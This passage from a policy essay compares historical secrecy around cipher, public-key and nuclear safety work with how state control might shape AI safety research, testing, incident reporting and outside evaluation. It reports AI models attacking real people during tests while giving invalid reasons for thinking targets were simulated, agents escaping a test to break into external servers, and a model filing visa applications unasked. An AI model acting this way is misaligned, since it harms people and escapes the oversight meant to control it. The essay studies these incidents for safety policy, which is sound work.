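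The critics' concern about the key was better supported. The committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". According to an internal NSA history, the agency wanted 48 bits rather than IBM's 64, and they settled on 56. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 someone could build a $72 million machine to try every DES key within a day. Most of the scientists the committee consulted correctly expected the cipher to be safe for at least five to ten years, but it stayed in use for much longer.

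The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 machine took about four and a half days on average to find a key, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. With a 64-bit key, the average search would have taken more than three years.

So the agency helped to close a weakness that a clever outsider could have exploited cheaply, and argued for one that only a rich attacker could exploit. That is roughly what one would expect from an organisation that both protects and breaks codes. (Users who understood the problem had a remedy, since encrypting a message three times with different keys made DES much stronger.)

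DES still greatly helped open research. The government published the whole algorithm, and academics who had never had a serious cipher to study spent the next twenty years attacking it. NIST credits DES with starting the study of encryption outside the military and concludes that ciphers designed in secret have often turned out to be weak.

### Britain's secret public-key methods

James Ellis worked for the communications security arm of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency. In the 1960s the armed forces had trouble distributing the huge numbers of secret keys they needed, and everyone assumed that secure messages were impossible without them. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he then read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a way to protect speech. The person receiving the call added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards, so the caller needed no secret.

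Ellis realised that the receiver could take part in encrypting a written message too. In 1970 he proved this was possible in principle by imagining enormous lookup tables, but he could not find a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the agency, found one in 1973. His *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973) describes essentially the same method as RSA, which was invented four years later. The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with this factoring method, but Ellis himself credits Cocks. Malcolm Williamson then found the method for agreeing on a key in public that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976.

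The agency did not put the idea to use at the time. In a speech, *Front doors and strong locks* (Hannigan, 2016), GCHQ's then director Robert Hannigan blamed the cost of computer processing and admitted that the agency had been "not instinctively keen to share with academia". Ellis recorded a technical doubt as well, writing in an internal paper in December 1977 that many colleagues feared an enemy could pose as the real recipient. Diffie and Hellman had already proposed digital signatures, which deal with this problem, and RSA had provided a practical way to make them. Ellis claims no equivalent discovery for the British group.

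GCHQ revealed the work only in 1997, shortly after Ellis's death. The secrecy harmed the public less than that date suggests, because outsiders rediscovered the main ideas within about four years of Cocks's note. Publication in 1973 might also have changed little for ordinary users, since few had computers or anyone to send encrypted messages to. But GCHQ deserves no credit for outsiders' quick rediscovery. Nobody knows how much longer secure internet commerce would have taken to develop if the Americans had kept the same secret or if Diffie and Hellman had chosen another subject.

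### Locks on a rival's weapons

Sometimes a government wants its enemy to have safety technology. A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. American officials began to take the idea seriously in 1960, when a congressional group touring NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft with little more than a young sentry to prevent unauthorised use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for nuclear weapons in Europe.

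An unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans as easily as a deliberate one, so officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's top lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at private meetings. The government could tell the Soviet Union that a lock was possible without explaining how to build one or revealing anything about the bomb.

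Soviet engineers did develop locks, though it is uncertain how much these hints helped them. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want locks, since they distrusted their officers at least as much as American leaders distrusted theirs.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), argues that whether two rivals can share safety technology depends on how complex it is as well as on their willingness to cooperate. A simple idea can be explained in a speech, but a complex system needs engineers from both sides to work together, often for years, and the closer they work, the more likely they are to reveal something about the weapons themselves. American and Russian laboratories were able to work together in the 1990s to improve the protection of Russian nuclear material, partly because their scientists had already built up some trust. Similar contacts with China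 had hardly begun when accusations of spying ended them in 1999.

On this argument, classification can do harm years before a government wants to share a safety technique. If the government has stopped its safety researchers from meeting their foreign counterparts, it may have no contacts abroad to explain the technique to.

### Safety work that only a state could do

A conventional explosive surrounds the nuclear material in an atomic bomb. Designers need to know whether a fire or crash that sets off the explosive at one point could cause a nuclear explosion. During a pause in nuclear testing, Los Alamos carried out 35 secret experiments on this in 1960 and 1961, using real bomb components with too little nuclear material for a large explosion. No company would have paid for this work, which required plutonium that no university could have obtained. The results helped designers fix weapons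 that were not reliably safe.

The AEC also paid for civilian safety research on a scale that power companies would not have matched. The titles in NRC's *ACRS 1965 Letter Reports* show that, on a single day in September 1965, the AEC's advisers reported on the reactor safety research programme and on a proposed series of tests that would put reactors through sudden power surges. The commission withheld the Brookhaven update that same year, so it was evidently much less willing to publish frightening results than to pay for safety research.

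Weapons engineers had more trouble getting officials to act on their findings. In 1974 Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical parts of American bombs, warned the government that some older weapons might not be safe in an accident. It had already developed better safety devices. Everyone involved had a clearance, but only Congress could put pressure on the Air Force, which kept one type of missile that worried the engineers on bombers standing ready for take-off until 1990. That year, laboratory directors told a Senate committee about the danger, and the defence secretary ordered the missiles off the aircraft.

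### Who could object, and who could find out

| Safety knowledge | Who held it | Delay before outsiders had it | How they got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident update, 1965 | AEC | 8 years | Information request |
| Leningrad accident, 1975 | Soviet ministries | More than 10 years | Disclosure after Chernobyl |
| Defence against differential attacks, 1974 | IBM and the NSA | About 16 years | Academic rediscovery |
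| Practical public-key encryption, 1973 | GCHQ | 3 to 4 years | Academic rediscovery |
| Locks on nuclear weapons, 1962 | US government | Months, for the basic idea | Deliberate disclosure |

Like the earlier precedents, these are only the cases that became public. When classified safety work prevented an accident, it left little evidence. Dangers that were kept secret but never led to an accident are also missing from the record, and nobody can say whether they outnumber the prevented accidents.

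An independent regulator probably mattered most when someone had to choose between a programme's schedule and its safety. The AEC and the Soviet ministries each made that choice about their own programmes. Independence did not guarantee that warnings would reach the operators who needed them, as Three Mile Island showed.

Outside critics needed both information and an official who had to answer them. The Union of Concerned Scientists had both at the cooling hearings. The DES critics had the algorithm and two workshops, but they could not make the NSA explain its advice. Working without much of the evidence, they were right about the key but wrong about the S-boxes.

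A **route for disclosure** has to exist before anyone needs it. The Freedom of Information Act took effect in 1967, two years after Brookhaven finished its update, so nobody could use it to request the study at the time. The Act also exempts properly classified documents, so the 1973 request would probably have failed if the AEC had been able to classify the study. For classified work, the realistic route was a congressional committee, and Sandia's warning took 16 years to come out that way.

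Independent rediscovery worked faster than any of these for public-key encryption, but it depends on the research being cheap. Biham and Shamir needed a published cipher, computers and patience. Outsiders could not have rediscovered what went wrong at Leningrad this way, because the Soviet state owned every RBMK reactor in the world.

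## What state control would mean for AI safety research

The same rule can help one kind of AI safety research and damage another. Security clearances might let researchers test a model against secret weapons data, but requiring them would shut out foreign colleagues who study why models deceive their users.

Most safety work falls into five kinds. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Testers measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a network. Other researchers look for ways to supervise models, often by having one model check another's reasoning and actions. Companies report incidents in which a model did something it should not have. Security staff try to prevent theft of the weights.

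The table shows what each would gain (+) and lose (−) under five kinds of state control. Nobody has tried most of these arrangements on AI, so the entries are judgements.

| Safety work | Informal requests | Prepublication review | Export licensing | Clearances | State ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | + nothing; − little | + little; − weeks per paper | + nothing; − foreign staff's access to the best models | + access to secret models; − foreign staff and university partners | + computing power; − most publication |
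| Dangerous-capability testing | + advice on real threats; − tests that officials want stopped | + a check for details that help attackers; − details others need to repeat the test | + little; − foreign testers | + secret threat data; − outside checks | + secret test sites; − independence from the developer |
| Supervising models | + examples from government users; − some contact with outside evaluators | + little; − published examples of failure | + nothing; − foreign staff, even on automated experiments | + study of secret uses; − outside critics | + one standard for every team; − comparison between companies |
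| Incident reporting | + early warning for officials; − some public reports | + removal of attack details; − speed | + nothing; − quick warnings to foreign partners | + fuller reports; − most readers | + power to order a fix; − anyone separate to report to |
| Securing weights | + warnings about spies; − almost nothing | + secrecy for defences; − little | + criminal penalties for transfers; − some foreign specialists | + vetted staff; − more foreign specialists | + military protection; − the spread of risk across companies |

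Interpretability research has the least to gain from state control. Its papers seldom help an attacker, so officials would have little reason to request changes, and reviews would mostly delay publication. But researchers need access to a model's internals to study it, so those without an export licence would have to use older or open models. Clearances would let some researchers study models trained on secret data, but without the university partners who test their methods. A state laboratory could give them more computing power than a company would, but it would probably classify their results, because an explanation of how a model does something well could help a rival build one.

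Researchers who test AI models for dangerous capabilities would gain more from state control than other safety researchers, because governments know things about weapons and hostile hackers that companies don't. Officials can tell testers what to look for, but they can also ask them to stop, as the NSA reportedly did with researchers working on code-breaking. A government reviewer may spot a detail that would help an attacker, but other researchers may need it to repeat the test. If the work requires security clearances, only people who have them can check the results. If the state owns the labs, testers and developers have the same employer, as they did at the Atomic Energy Commission.

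Researchers who study AI supervision need examples of models getting past their monitors. Government users could supply some, and cleared researchers could study models doing secret work. But a reviewer might well cut such examples from a paper because they also show how to evade a monitor, and outsiders would find it harder to criticise the method without them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that export rules can cover internal tools and automated agents that send prompts to a controlled model. Supervision experiments are built largely from such tools, so a foreign researcher might need a licence without ever using the model directly. A state owner could impose one monitoring standard on everybody, but there would be no competing standard to compare it with.

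Each form of state control would affect incident reporting differently. Officials can informally request an early incident report that the public never sees. Government review can remove a working attack from a report, but it can also delay the warning to other companies. A licence requirement could delay warnings to foreign partners. Staff with security clearances can record every detail, but only a few people are allowed to read what they write. If the state owned the developer, it could order a fix at once, but staff would have no separate regulator to approach if it ignored the problem.

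Securing model weights is the exception, because secrecy is the purpose of the work. Companies benefit from intelligence about spies and from keeping their defences private. Export penalties deter some insiders and background checks catch others, though spies still got into the Manhattan Project. The main drawbacks are the loss of foreign security engineers and, under state ownership, the risk of putting everything worth stealing in one place.

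### The classifier for nuclear queries

The best example of useful absorption is a small collaboration between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons. Starting in 2024, NNSA staff spent a year testing in a secure environment whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They then helped Anthropic build a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as worrying or harmless.

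The agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they could not pool everything they knew. The agency therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial test cases, ran the classifier on them, and sent the results back for the agency to check. They repeated this until the labels improved.

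In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags an average of one harmless prompt in 27 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80.

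When real threats are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most flags false. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is harmful and that the classifier flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About ten of every eleven flags would be false. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic during a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about the news. A second system, which reviewed groups of flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

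This is a very limited form of absorption, since the agency shaped one safeguard and did not direct the company's research. Anthropic could publish the error rates and said it would share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The arrangement also suited nuclear safeguards unusually well, because the Energy Department and its predecessors have spent about eighty years deciding which nuclear facts are dangerous. No agency has a comparable list of signs that a model is deceiving its supervisors. Most of the expertise on that kind of deception is in companies, universities and nonprofits, so a government has less to offer in return for secrecy.

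### Tests that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can criticise the nuclear classifier because Anthropic published its results, but they cannot criticise the NSA's test of cyber capability under Executive Order 14409 in the same way, because its questions and passing mark are secret. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do badly on questions it had seen. But a benchmark can be too easy, too hard or out of date, and outside researchers often find such faults by running it.

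Official opinions can be hard to check even when they become public. After the government lifted its June controls on Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that the model's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Days before the controls began, according to The Stack, a team leader at Britain's AI Security Institute had reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of the same model, meaning a single technique that defeats its safeguards across many kinds of request. Both assessments may have been right, because Anthropic added a new filter between them and strong safeguards can still have weaknesses. Without the British comment, the public would have heard only the reassuring assessment.

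Testers do better work when a company lets them see more. Anthropic gave American and British government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores so that they could tell when an attack was getting closer to success and adjust it. Such access needs trust and some confidentiality, which is a fair argument for involving governments, though a weaker one for involving only one government.

### Britain loses and regains early access

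Britain's institute has shown what a foreign government can add to safety research. After Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during the institute's July tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. The study is useful to anyone who plans to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, since that reasoning may contain invalid justifications. The institute published the study even though the original incident happened in its own tests.

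By then the institute had nearly lost its early access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute beforehand, which the Financial Times called a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

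If so, officials had applied it loosely. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release around the start of September, although American officials may have finished with it by then. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the institute was also able to test Mythos 5 while that model was restricted to selected American organisations.

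By 12 October the Trump administration had reversed its request, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether this would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Other foreign testers have had less success. The European Union's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 only after months of talks, by which time Anthropic had released the model's successor.

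Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, an American rule that shuts out the British institute would reduce the total amount of testing as well as move it to Washington. A rule that let American testers go first, with a short, fixed deadline, would do much less harm, because the British institute could still test before release.

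### Foreign staff and clearances

The June export order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the order covered people defending allied countries' networks.

A rule requiring security clearances would exclude more of a company's staff than an ordinary deemed-export rule, because the US government gives clearances almost exclusively to citizens, while deemed-export rules exempt permanent residents. A safety researcher with a green card could therefore keep working on a project under a deemed-export rule but could have to leave it if clearances were required.

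It is uncertain how many people this would affect. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working in the United States, about 37 per cent had taken their first degree there and about 38 per cent in China. These figures are a poor guide to citizenship, since many of these people have been naturalised and some Americans study abroad. They also cover AI research in general, and there seems to be no good public figure for safety teams. Still, a clearance rule would probably exclude more than a few people from a large laboratory.

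Capabilities teams employ foreigners too, so a clearance rule would slow both kinds of work, but it would probably slow safety research more relative to its size. A company can build a better model with its own staff, but safety researchers also depend on students, academics and small nonprofits who check the company's methods for mistakes. Few of those people could get a clearance, and fewer could wait months for one. Officials could reduce the damage by requiring clearances only for work that uses secret data or involves attacks on real systems. Interpretability and most research on supervision would then be exempt.

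### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of sensitive information (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, The Straits Times, 2026). No government was involved, but the dispute concerned contact between a laboratory's staff and an outside evaluator, and any secrecy rule would also affect such contact.

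In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further details.

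Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

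OpenAI said instead that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its work required a high degree of trust, but did not say what information they had shared or with whom.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs to stop employees from sharing security details, even with a trusted evaluator, and the three may have broken a rule that was clear to everyone else. METR's report shows that OpenAI had allowed a substantial outside investigation. But if Korbak's account is accurate, someone whose duties included talking to an evaluator could not tell which conversations would get him fired. Other staff would then have good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

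Classification would increase the penalties for misjudging a rule. Employees who can lose their job for misjudging a company policy could also lose their clearance, their career or, in serious cases, their freedom for misjudging a classification rule. A classified project with outside evaluators would need written rules on what each evaluator may receive, and its staff would need a way to get quick answers when they are unsure.

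### Would control slow capabilities or hide failures?

Supporters of state control can argue that it would slow work on dangerous capabilities more than safety research, because officials restrict research that frightens them and have little reason to interfere with the rest. The reported pause in code-breaking research fits this argument. It stopped dangerous work at three companies, but also some of the testing that defenders need.

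Restrictions on release have done much less to slow development. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 two months after the government lifted its controls on their predecessors. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it launched Opus 5.5 three weeks later, on the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and these were the models the White House wanted kept from British testers. So in September the laboratories kept releasing models while one of the main outside testers had to wait, though officials soon backed down.

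A fixed review before release would also put outside researchers further behind the company. Suppose a company finishes a model every twelve weeks and each one spends 30 days in review. The company can train its next model during the review, so it need not lose any time. Outside researchers still get twelve weeks with each model before the next is released, but they start 30 days later, when the company is further along with its next model.

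So far officials have demanded to hear about failures, although critics of state control predict that it would lead officials to hide failures while capabilities grew in secret. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing. The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report security incidents and fix them, calling this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force specified no penalties in its statement, but it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

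A duty to tell the government does not oblige a company to tell the public. Anthropic published its own report on the incidents but did not name the systems involved, and the description of the visa applications came from a State Department official. If companies came to see a confidential report as enough, the public would learn less about such incidents, even though officials would learn more.

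Public disclosure has already affected how Anthropic describes its own risks. In an assessment of Fable 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about its models in cybersecurity tests. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's simulations Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic might have made the same improvement in private, but outsiders could not then have questioned the remaining 30 per cent.

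Export licensing of weights best supports the optimistic prediction, provided that it does not restrict papers or foreign colleagues. It makes dangerous models harder to spread and gives companies a reason to guard them. Narrow requests and reviews that cover only working attacks could also restrain capabilities while hindering safety research fairly little. Unrecorded requests are riskier, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials have suppressed an attack or an embarrassing test.

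Security clearances support the pessimistic prediction, because they exclude outside critics without changing the government's reasons for wanting better models. State ownership could support either prediction, since an owner can halt a training run more easily than anyone else can. But a government that took over a laboratory to stay ahead of China would have little reason to halt one, and it would also control the evidence that the model was unsafe.

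### Proposals for keeping safety work open

One response is to let independent experts see the secrets. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the standards the NSA uses to judge models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on money from the government rather than from the developers whose models they would assess. But several already work for the agencies they would be checking, and those agencies would keep the final decision. Such an assessor might catch technical errors but would be in a poor position to accuse its main customer of hiding a danger. A partial remedy would be to let it send its findings directly to Congress.

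**Exemptions for published safety findings** would allow researchers to publish certain kinds of work, such as methods for detecting deception, without a licence or a review. Export law already protects much published research, and an exemption could provide similar protection under any new rules on review or clearances. It would be hard to decide what counts as safety research. A company could describe almost any improvement in reliability that way, and a paper on bypassing safeguards helps attackers as well as the people who repair them. The exemption might also have to cover model outputs, which papers on supervision often depend on. Just Security points out that the debate over export controls has largely ignored these outputs. The exemption would also be of little use to researchers who cannot get access to the model.

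Under tiered disclosure, the public would get the main finding, vetted researchers would get the method, and only a few people would get anything that amounts to an attack. The nuclear classifier worked roughly this way, with the agency keeping its secrets, Anthropic getting the warning signs, and the public getting the error rates. The weakness is that somebody has to assign people to tiers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that standards for access to frontier models are fragmented and set case by case by laboratories. If the US government assigned the tiers instead, it could put British testers in the top one month and remove them the next. Vetted researchers might also hesitate to criticise whoever vetted them.

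Some critics want to make testing compulsory instead. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Britain could refuse to let a company sell a model until the institute had tested it. But if the US government forbade the company to hand the model over, the company would have to break American law or leave the British market.

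Whistleblower protection would help when these arrangements failed. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks to managers or the authorities. It does not clearly protect a researcher who talks to a private evaluator such as METR, but a stronger law could also cover reports to approved evaluators. Classified work is harder, because cleared staff can usually take a complaint to an inspector general or a congressional committee but cannot give secrets to the press or to uncleared experts. The official may not understand the complaint, and may have to ask the same laboratory whether its model is dangerous.
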